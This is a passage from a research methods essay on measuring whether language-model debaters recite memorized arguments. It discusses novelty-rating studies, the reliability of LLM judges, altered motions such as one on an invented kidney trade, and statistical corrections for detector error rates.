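| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

The n-gram measure and embedding distance both changed more with paraphrasing than with a change of plot, although the effect of paraphrasing on embedding distance was small enough to pass the developers' test of equivalence. Plot is probably the closest of these features to the content of an argument, so this is another reason not to use either measure alone to judge whether an argument is new.

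*GENIE* relies on a model to judge similarity, and human annotators checked the model's judgments on 3,000 pairs of answers. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, and with the model at 0.66. The developers have not tested the method on argumentative essays.

#### Features for arguments

An argument version would need its own features, and these could be a starting point:

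| Feature | Question about a speech on the organ trade |
|---|---|
| Claim | What would a legal market change? |
| Mechanism | How would the market bring that change about? |
| Evidence | Which case, figure or source supports the claim? |
| People affected | Who gains or loses? |
| Value | Why does the change matter? |
| Policy detail | Which rules would govern the market? |
| Reply | How does the speaker answer the other side's last point? |

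*GENIE*'s treatment of missing answers would also have to change. For each question, it ignores texts that don't answer it, so that texts can't gain novelty by leaving things out. But if no other speech mentions lawsuits, a question about compensation has no answers to compare with the court-award argument, and the argument drops out of the score. There might not even be a question about compensation, because the questions come only from the prompt. A version for arguments should list any consideration that only one speech raises and have a person check it.

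Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) scored some of these features in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*. They used 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by mostly older language models, on car-free cities and the US Electoral College. A model extracted each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals. The researchers then measured how rare its structure, claims and evidence were, and how deep its reasoning was.

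The average rarity of the claims was 0.170 for students and 0.037 for models. The evidence in the models' essays was also less rare, but their structure and depth were about the same as the students'. The final score combines the four measures and multiplies the result by a rating of logical quality. It averaged −0.015 for students and −0.001 for models, so it doesn't show that the models' claims and evidence were less rare.

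The multiplication also causes a problem that Inoshita and colleagues don't mention. An essay of below-average originality has a negative score, and multiplying that score by a low quality rating moves it up toward zero. If two essays both start at −1, the one with perfect logic stays at −1 and the one with poor logic rises to −0.5, so the worse essay gets the higher score. Separate scores for originality and quality would avoid this.

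The scores also depend on which model does the extraction and rates quality. When Inoshita and colleagues tried three different models, the average correlation between the final scores was 0.465. Evidence was the most stable feature, at 0.616, and structure the least, at 0.232. Rankings of structural rarity based on only 30 to 50 essays had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the full results. It took about 300 essays to reach 0.8, and few motions have that many recorded speeches. Inoshita and colleagues did not compare any of the scores with experts' judgments of originality.

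### Searching for the source

Raters who are allowed to search for sources can identify an argument as unoriginal even if they have never read it before. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from studies of research proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts review proposals written by people and by a language model, and the experts rated the model's as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, then asked 13 experts to assume that model-written documents were copied and to look for the originals.

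The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, all new proposals on topics the experts knew well, using Si and colleagues' method. The other 14 were examples that the developers of two research-writing systems had published. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works.

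Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5, who confirmed such scores for 24% of the documents. Including cases where those authors couldn't be reached raises the share to 36%.

One of the copied documents was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It described a way to measure a language model's uncertainty, and each step matched a step in a 2023 paper, but under a new name. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the match. They had been judging novelty and feasibility, and nobody had asked them to look for a source.

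#### Suspicious raters

Telling raters to expect copying can make them find too much of it. Gupta and Pruthi's instructions to their experts suggested the attitude "Let me find the original paper to prove this point", and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. The experts could also choose which three of five proposals to assess, and they may have picked the ones that looked easiest to trace.

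The study also had no human baseline, because the experts searched only for the sources of model-written documents. The 24% therefore doesn't show that the model borrowed more than people do.

A study of debate could fix both problems fairly easily. Raters would receive argument units from people and models in random order, without knowing which was which. They would have the same amount of time to search for a source for each unit, and would record the closest one they found. Someone who had not done the search would then decide whether that source made the same claim for the same reason.

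The rubric would need to change as well. A score of 5 for a research proposal requires a whole method to match, but an argument may be only a sentence long and have hundreds of earlier sources. The three answers in the sample question about the court award would suit arguments better.

#### Finding a source and recognizing it

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether programs could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and gave these to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models could see the original paper, they recognized 89% of the copies. When they relied on memory, GPT-4o recognized 32.7% and Claude 1.3%. With a search engine for academic papers, they recognized 68.5% and 51.3%. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin found none of the 36 copies that the researchers submitted to it.

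Both models are old, and newer ones would probably find more sources. Every document in the test was a copy, so a program that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the models would label an original proposal as copied. Still, the models did better when they were given the source, which suggests that finding it is harder than recognizing it.

### How reliable model raters are

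Several studies from 2026 tested newer models as judges of novelty, but only on scientific work. No study appears to have compared models' ratings of new debate arguments with those of human experts.

The most thorough study is *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, by Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026). They selected abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, some from highly rated papers whose originality reviewers had praised and some from poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas given only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ones. Six models then judged the ideas individually and in pairs.

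In one test, the instructions included a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Removing that sentence cut GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a model-written idea by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed the verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. This is a serious problem even if some labels were wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

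The prompt wording that worked best for one model often worked badly for another. When judges rated single ideas, deleting the definition of novelty helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hurt GPT-5.4. More reasoning made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Asking judges to compare ideas instead of rating them one at a time made their verdicts more stable for human-written ideas, but not when the pairs included ideas by models, which is the case that matters for debates between models.

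Unstable ratings can also change which of two systems looks more original. Sternlicht and colleagues had models compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker generator. Changing only the instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A claim that one debater is more original than another should therefore hold under several reasonable wordings of the instructions.

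#### Search results can mislead a model

Giving the judges abstracts of five related papers helped less than one might expect. In one case, a model correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After the model was given one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. A model could dismiss the clinic's deposit in the same way if it was given one article on the safety of kidney sellers and another on refundable deposits.

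The opposite error occurred too. A model first recognized an idea as a broad combination of known parts, then called it novel because the papers it had been given contained nothing similar. Anyone asking a model to rate arguments should tell it that a short list of sources is incomplete, and that combining two known ideas can be a contribution.

A more powerful search did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run unlimited web searches. It still scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the standard five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

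#### Models that prefer model-written ideas

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that models and experts could reach opposite conclusions about novelty. They reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers, then had models write new questions from the same background literature. Model judges scored each question from 0 to 3 for originality, for non-obviousness and for how well it addressed a gap in earlier work. The judges gave the model-written questions high scores and usually preferred them to the questions from the papers, while experts in the field preferred those from the papers.

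The scoring rule explains part of the judges' preference for the models' questions. A model had five chances to win, because it wrote five questions for each background and only its best one had to beat the single question from the paper. But the rule doesn't explain why the preference grew when judges saw all the questions together, since it was the same in both conditions. The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the preference, because a language model had phrased the papers' questions too.

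The experts found many of the model-written questions narrow, for example because they were about a detail of a single earlier paper. Judges tended to miss this unless instructed to check for it. A debater could similarly get a high novelty rating by attaching a trivial detail to a stock argument. Asking raters separately whether the new part changes the argument would help catch this.

Long speeches may cause further errors. *NovBench* (2026) examined two models closely and reports that they often missed some of a paper's new contributions when there were several. The models also exaggerated strengths and added details that were not in the text. This is another reason to give a model one argument unit at a time.

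Earlier results on debate and essays give little reason to expect better ratings of arguments. DeepSeek-Chat labelled most repeated claims as new in Lai's study, and the automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favoured common arguments. For now, a model is more useful for proposing possible sources, which people can then read and judge. This is slow but feasible. A computer science professor took about five hours to check 30 of Sternlicht and colleagues' hardest pairs, or ten minutes per pair. If each argument unit took as long, one expert could check 100 units in about 17 hours.

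## Testing whether a match is evidence of recitation

If a model says that a legal market in organs would save patients on the waiting list, its argument will match an item in almost any reference collection on the subject. Recitation is one explanation, but there are at least three others:

- The model worked the argument out for itself. Anyone who knows that patients die waiting for kidneys can get there in a step or two.
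- The argument was in material the model received, such as the prompt or an article that a search tool retrieved.
- The opponent raised the argument, and the model had to restate it to answer it.

A researcher can test whether an argument depended on supplied material or the opponent's speech by recording everything the model read, then rerunning the debate without the retrieved articles or with a different opposing speech. If the model still makes the argument, it didn't depend on what was removed or replaced. If the argument disappears, the model may have copied it or given a stock reply to something the opponent said.

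Opening speeches written without a search tool avoid both problems. For *Debatable Intelligence*, GPT-4.1 wrote 152 opening speeches from a prompt that gave little more than the motion and a length of 600 words. A match in one of these speeches can't come from retrieved material or an opponent, so it must come from recall, independent reasoning or an error by the matcher.

Independent reasoning is much harder to rule out as the cause of a match. A researcher can alter the motion so that a stock argument fails, use a motion that arose after the model's training cutoff, or search and edit the training text. These tests all rely on a detector, the procedure that extracts argument units and flags some as recited. Measuring how often the detector is wrong requires transcripts whose sources are known.

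### Transcripts with known sources

Some of the older speeches in the *Debatable Intelligence* data consist entirely of borrowed material. Programs made them by joining arguments that people had written about the motion. These arguments came from two published collections. A researcher can use both as the reference collection, run the detector on the speeches and count how many of the borrowed arguments it flags.

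This mostly tests whether the detector divides speeches correctly and finds exact matches. To test it on paraphrases, a person or a model could reword the arguments before joining them, and someone else could check that each argument's claim and reason stayed the same.

#### DeepDebater

A more realistic source is DeepDebater, which Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. DeepDebater writes all eight speeches of a policy debate. Groups of language-model agents search more than 3 million evidence cards from school and college debates, choose the evidence and draft the arguments. A reviewing agent can send a draft back. The design requires every substantive claim to be traceable to a card, so a researcher can look up each claim's source. The transcripts are public.

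DeepDebater's cards seem to contain the evidence their tags describe. Five debate coaches rated how well the tag on each card summarized the evidence, and DeepDebater's tags averaged 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for tags by human debaters. However, the coaches rated only three of the system's arguments and three human ones, in three rounds.

A case may be new even if every claim in it has a source. In policy debate, an argument for a plan is usually a chain of cards. One card might give evidence that thousands of patients need dialysis, another that a legal market would provide them with kidneys, and a third that hospitals with fewer dialysis patients could afford more nurses. The links could each be decades old even if nobody had joined them before. A researcher should therefore label the links and the chain separately.

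#### R-Debater

*R-Debater* provides harder examples because it was designed to adapt old material instead of repeating it. The system extracts keywords from the current debate, searches a collection of 1,000 debates from Chinese-language tournaments for speeches that contain them, and ranks these by their cosine similarity to the current debate. It gives priority to speeches that scored well for their use of standard patterns of reasoning, such as arguing from an example or from expert opinion. It then drafts a reply and revises it until another agent accepts it.

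In one debate, the motion was that society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture. The system retrieved the case of Meituan, a technology company whose employee feedback programmes had improved its culture and productivity. It replied that many successful companies had used employee feedback to improve their culture and efficiency, which dropped the company's name and turned one example into many. In the published English version, the reply and the retrieved case share no run of more than three words, so a search for long n-grams would miss the connection.

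A search record shows what a debater received, which may differ from what it used. In the same reply, the system also argued that questioning a company's practices is not the same as disorder, a point that came from its analysis of a flaw in the opponent's reasoning. A person therefore has to read each argument unit and decide which retrieved item, if any, it came from.

#### The Touché debates

The closest thing to a labelled set of model debates comes from Touché, an annual competition for argumentation systems. In its *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025* task, systems debated a simulated user in replies of up to 60 words, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 arguments. Eight systems each gave five replies on each of 100 topics, 4,000 in total, and the data include the arguments retrieved for each reply. Human experts judged a sample of the replies on several criteria, including whether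 the reply could be deduced from the retrieved arguments.

Deducible replies are not quite the same as recited ones, since a debater could deduce a new conclusion from retrieved premises, or ignore the retrieved arguments and recite something from memory. Still, the labels connect models' replies to specific sources, and a researcher could add a recitation label to the same replies.

The competition also shows that automatic judges can do badly at this. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*, compared 13 language-model evaluators with the experts. The highest F1 score for deducibility was 0.30, compared with 0.38 for a program that always answered yes. The experts judged about 24% of all replies deducible, but only 15% to 20% of those that each evaluator accepted, so an accepted reply was less likely to be deducible than one picked at random.

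One reason may be that some evaluators were not given the sources. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, describe the six evaluators their team entered. The part of the prompt they published has places for the topic, the argument and the reply, but none for the retrieved arguments, so an evaluator given only these would have to guess whether the reply came from a retrieved argument.

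Miyaguchi and Johnston also found that evaluators can agree closely and still be wrong. Scores from two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.84. In one exchange, a system that should have opposed the user agreed that the Earth is round. All six evaluators passed the reply on all four of the competition's criteria, but the official annotators failed it on all four. If two related models both flag an argument as recited, the second flag adds little evidence that it was.

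The debaters' own scores are harder to interpret. The overview reports that between 2% and 31% of each language-model system's replies were deducible, compared with 100% for a simple system that repeated a retrieved claim word for word. Kiesel and colleagues say these scores came from whichever automatic evaluator agreed best with the experts, while Miyaguchi and Johnston say they came from official annotations. If an automatic evaluator produced them, they could be far off, so a researcher should use the experts' own labels.

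#### Retrieval and memory

A detector tested on these transcripts will probably do worse on arguments that a model recalls from its training. A retrieved argument is in the model's context while it writes, so the wording is likely to stay fairly close to the source. A recalled argument may blend hundreds of versions. The retrieved argument is also certain to be in the reference collection, whereas a recalled one may come from a text that the researcher doesn't have.

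To get labelled examples of recall, a researcher could invent arguments that appear nowhere else, fine-tune an open model on texts that contain them, then have the model debate without access to those texts. If an invented argument turned up in a speech, it would almost certainly have come from training. The researcher would need to vary the wording and the number of copies, since a few repetitions made a big difference in Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors.

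Units that are definitely not recited are harder to find. The best candidates are arguments that depend on a fact the researcher has just made up, and altered motions can provide such arguments. Speeches by expert debaters are unsuitable because experts recite too.

### Altered motions

A debate has no answer key, but a researcher can create part of one by changing the facts so that a stock argument no longer applies. The idea comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which treats the correct answer to a task as a function of both the input x and the assumed conditions w:

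answer = f(x, w)

The researchers changed w but kept the general method for solving the task. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 is written as 10, and the carried 1 makes the next column add up to 10 as well, so the answer is 100. A model that has learned how to carry can adjust to base 9, but one that has only memorized sums will answer 89.

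A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new condition. The researchers checked for this by asking a much simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9. If a model passes this check but gets the sum wrong, it is less likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

An unusual condition can still be familiar to a model. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Altered tasks can also be harder than the originals, which would lower scores even without recitation. The models in this study date from 2023, but these problems apply to any test of this kind.

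#### Distinguishing recitation from difficulty

Later studies show why a researcher should look for a specific error, not just worse performance. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often giving the well-known solution even though it no longer fitted. That error is good evidence of recitation because the altered puzzle gives no reason to make it.

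A drop in score is much weaker evidence of recitation when the model doesn't give the original answer to the altered question. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each and replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by as much as 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. But when they got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so familiar content helped them in some way other than supplying the answer. Some models even got worse at finding answers that the text stated outright.

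A debater could give a weaker speech on an altered motion because the subject is strange, so the researcher should count how often the debater makes the stock argument that no longer applies, and treat a drop in overall quality as a separate result.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, used questions that are more like debate motions because they have no single right answer. One asks what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.4 scored each response on whether the text supported its causal links and on a list of criteria, which included keeping to the premise. GPT-5.5 did best of six recent models, with 64.6 out of 100, though it is closely related to the judge. Wang and colleagues call it "premise drift" when a response slips back into real-world assumptions, which is the error an altered motion is meant to reveal.

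#### An altered motion on the organ trade

The following invented motion removes the shortage on which the waiting-list argument depends:

> In this country, hospitals grow new kidneys from patients' own cells, and nobody waits for a transplant. Drug companies want human kidneys for testing medicines, but the law forbids anyone to sell one. We should legalize the sale of kidneys.

The motion includes drug companies as buyers so that the debater has something to defend. Sellers could still earn money, the market could still help medical research, and people could still claim a right to sell parts of their own bodies. Without a buyer, the motion would be so odd that the researcher could learn very little from a poor speech.

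The test also needs a control motion that is about as long and strange but leaves the stock argument intact:

> In this country, hospitals grow new skin from patients' own cells, but thousands of people are waiting for a kidney. Hospitals and drug companies both want human kidneys, but the law forbids anyone to sell one. We should legalize the sale of kidneys.

To check comprehension, the researcher can ask the debater how long patients in each country wait for a kidney, using a separate conversation because asking during the debate would give it a hint. The debater then gives, say, 50 speeches on each motion, and a person sorts its statements about waiting patients. The examples below are invented.

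| Statement in a speech on the altered motion | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A legal market would save patients who now die on the waiting list. | Recitation, if the debater passed the comprehension check |
| If the laboratories ever failed, patients would need people who were willing to sell. | Adaptation of a stock argument |
| Laboratories could never grow enough kidneys, so people would still wait. | Dispute over the premise, counted separately |
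| No mention of waiting patients | No evidence of recitation |

Suppose the waiting-list argument appears unchanged in 45 of the 50 control speeches and 10 of the 50 altered ones. Those 10 altered speeches are good evidence that the debater sometimes recites the argument without checking whether it fits. The drop from 45 to 10 suggests that the debater usually does check. But the drop doesn't show that the debater worked out the argument in the control speeches, because a debater can recall an argument and then notice that it is relevant.

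The test cannot detect recitation of stock arguments that apply to both the original and the altered motion. The right to control one's own body is one such argument, so a debater could recite it in all 100 speeches without making a mistake. To test that argument, the researcher would need another altered motion to which it doesn't apply, perhaps one in which the kidneys for sale come from pigs.

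Yan and colleagues also tried adding a notice to the prompt for their altered school problems. A study of debate could compare speeches with and without a warning that the facts may differ from the real world. If the debater stops making the waiting-list argument when warned, it can apparently take the new facts into account but doesn't always do so unprompted.

Good altered motions take time to write. Wang and colleagues kept only 36% of the 611 questions they considered. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI agent draft their questions and answers, but people had to correct almost half of them. Each Wikipedia text took about two hours. A debate study might need fewer questions per text, but someone would still have to decide which stock arguments the new facts rule out.

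Altered motions also help to estimate how often the detector wrongly flags new material. If a debater argues that the drug companies in this invented country should publish their test results in return for access to kidneys, the argument uses facts that were not in the debater's training text. The general principle may still be old, so a person should first remove arguments that clearly transfer an old principle to the new facts. The estimate is the share of the remaining arguments that the detector flags.

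### Motions that arose after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a case for a motion that nobody had thought of before its training ended. If it still makes the same arguments as human debaters, it either worked them out or adapted them from other motions.

Suppose a company starts selling laboratory-grown kidneys after a model's training cutoff, and the motion is "We should ban the export of laboratory-grown kidneys." A debater might say that a ban would create a black market, which is an old argument that fits many motions. A new motion therefore tests for memorized cases about that motion, but transfer remains a possible explanation.

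The reference collection should consist of texts people wrote after the motion arose, so that the model can't have read them. For the recent forums that Kim and colleagues studied, models asked for diverse arguments still produced more than half of the main arguments people had made, although some of the models may have seen the forums in training.

A comparison with older motions shows how much memory might contribute. Suppose a model's match rate is 80% on older motions and 60% on new ones, while people's rate is 70% on older motions and 65% on new ones. People's rate fell by 5 points, perhaps because the new motions have less obvious arguments or a less complete reference collection. The model's rate fell by 20 points, 15 more than people's. One would expect this larger drop if the model had memorized cases for the older motions, provided that the two sets are otherwise similar.

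Keeping the test debates out of a retrieval system's collection isn't enough, because the language models behind the system may have read them during training. *R-Debater* was tested on 32 debates outside the 1,000 it could search, but all the transcripts came from public sources. Using debates held after the models' training cutoffs would avoid this problem, as long as the models had no web search and their developers had reported the cutoffs accurately.

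### Searching and editing the training text

With a fully open model, a researcher can search the training text for an argument with a tool such as OLMoTrace, but a match shows only that the model could have memorized it. A more direct test is to remove the argument from the training text and retrain the model. If the new model still makes the argument, it can do so without having read it. When Liu and colleagues tried this with memorized passages, leftover near-copies were a problem, and arguments would be harder to remove. For example, someone might have to find and delete every text that connects legal organ sales with shorter waiting lists, including newspaper columns, economics papers and blog comments.

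Deleting that much text could also remove facts a debater needs to reason, for example that patients die waiting. If the new model then failed to make the argument, the researcher wouldn't know whether this was because the argument had been removed or because the facts behind it had. A narrower experiment could remove an obscure argument that appears in only a few documents and leave those facts in place. Retraining is expensive, so it is practical mainly for small models, which may be too weak to debate well.

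### How detector errors affect the results

Suppose a detector flags 80% of recited argument units and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The chance that a flagged unit is actually recited depends on how common recitation is, as the table shows for 100 units.

| Recited units | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| 40 | 32 | 12 | 73% |
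| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |

In every row, the detector flags 80% of recited units and 20% of the others. When 70 of the 100 units are recited, it flags 56 of them and 6 of the other 30, so 56 of its 62 flags are correct. When only 10 are recited, it flags 8 of them and 18 of the other 90, so 18 of its 26 flags are wrong. A detector that seems reliable on debaters who recite a lot could therefore wrongly flag many units from an original debater.

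A researcher can still estimate how much a group of debaters recites, even if many individual flags are wrong. Let p be the true share of recited units, s the share of recited units that the detector flags, and f the share of other units that it flags. The share of all units it flags, q, is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the detector flags 62 of the 100 units, then p = (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70. If it flags 26, then p = 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10. Both match the true shares in the table.

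Unlike the correction for matchers described earlier, this one doesn't require people to check a sample of the speeches under study. It uses error rates from labelled transcripts, and those rates have to be accurate. If the detector wrongly flags 25% of new units instead of 20%, a flagged share of 26% implies that only about 2% of units are recited, not 10%. At a flagged share of 62%, the same change only lowers the estimate from 70% to 67%. Claims that a debater hardly ever recites therefore need an especially careful estimate of f.

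Errors in s matter most when recitation is common. Suppose a detector catches 80% of arguments copied from retrieved text but only 60% of those recalled from training, and wrongly flags 20% of new arguments. If 70% of a model's arguments are recalled and the rest are new, the detector will flag 48% of them. A researcher who assumes s is 80% will calculate p as 0.28 ÷ 0.60, or 47%, and underestimate recitation by about a third. This is the main danger of estimating s only from retrieval-based debaters such as DeepDebater.

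Human and model speeches may also need separate error rates. If 40% of the units in both are recited, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of people's new units and 30% of the model's, it will flag 44% of the human units and 50% of the model's. The model might then appear to recite more than people do. The detector could easily have a higher false-positive rate for the model if the model states its new arguments in general terms that resemble items in the collection.

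If q is lower than f, the formula gives a negative share. Small negative values can occur by chance when little or nothing is recited, but a large negative value means the error rates don't apply to these speeches.

### Reporting the results

The *Debatable Intelligence* data are a convenient starting point for a human baseline. They include 152 speeches by expert debaters and 152 by GPT-4.1, with two from each group on each of 76 motions. The experts' speeches are transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote in paragraphs, with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. An extractor may find the model's speeches easier to divide up, so a person should check the extractor's output for both groups.

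#### Uncertainty across motions

Argument units about the same motion are not independent. For example, a gap in the list for the organ trade can affect every speech on that motion, and adding more speeches won't correct the error.

Suppose a study has 20 motions with 25 units each, and half of the 500 units match. If the units were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. In the extreme case where either all or none of a motion's units match, the study effectively has only 20 observations, and the margin is about 22 points. Most studies will fall between these figures, so counting every unit as separate evidence can make the results look much more precise than they are.

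Tighidet and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole documents, since each document had many related questions. A debate study can resample whole motions. With 76 motions, a program draws 76 at random, allowing repeats, and takes every human and model speech on each motion it draws. It calculates the difference between the human and model match rates, then repeats the process several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

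The error rates s and f are estimates too, so the program should also resample the labelled transcripts and recalculate both rates each time. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, particularly if the rates come from only a few debates.

#### Separate figures for each degree of reuse

A single match rate can hide large differences in how debaters use known material. In these invented results, 75% of both groups' units match something:

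| Degree of reuse | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reuse | 2% | 2% |
| Paraphrase | 28% | 53% |
| New support | 35% | 10% |
| Transfer | 10% | 10% |
| No match | 25% | 25% |

The people and the model make known points equally often, but the people are much more likely to back them with reasons of their own. The totals alone would make the two groups look equally original.

The detector's error rates should also be measured separately for each row, because the detector may misclassify one degree of reuse as another. If it misclassified a third of the new support as paraphrase, the paraphrase figures would rise to about 40% for people and 56% for the model. The difference would shrink from 25 points to about 17, even though the total match rates would still be correct.
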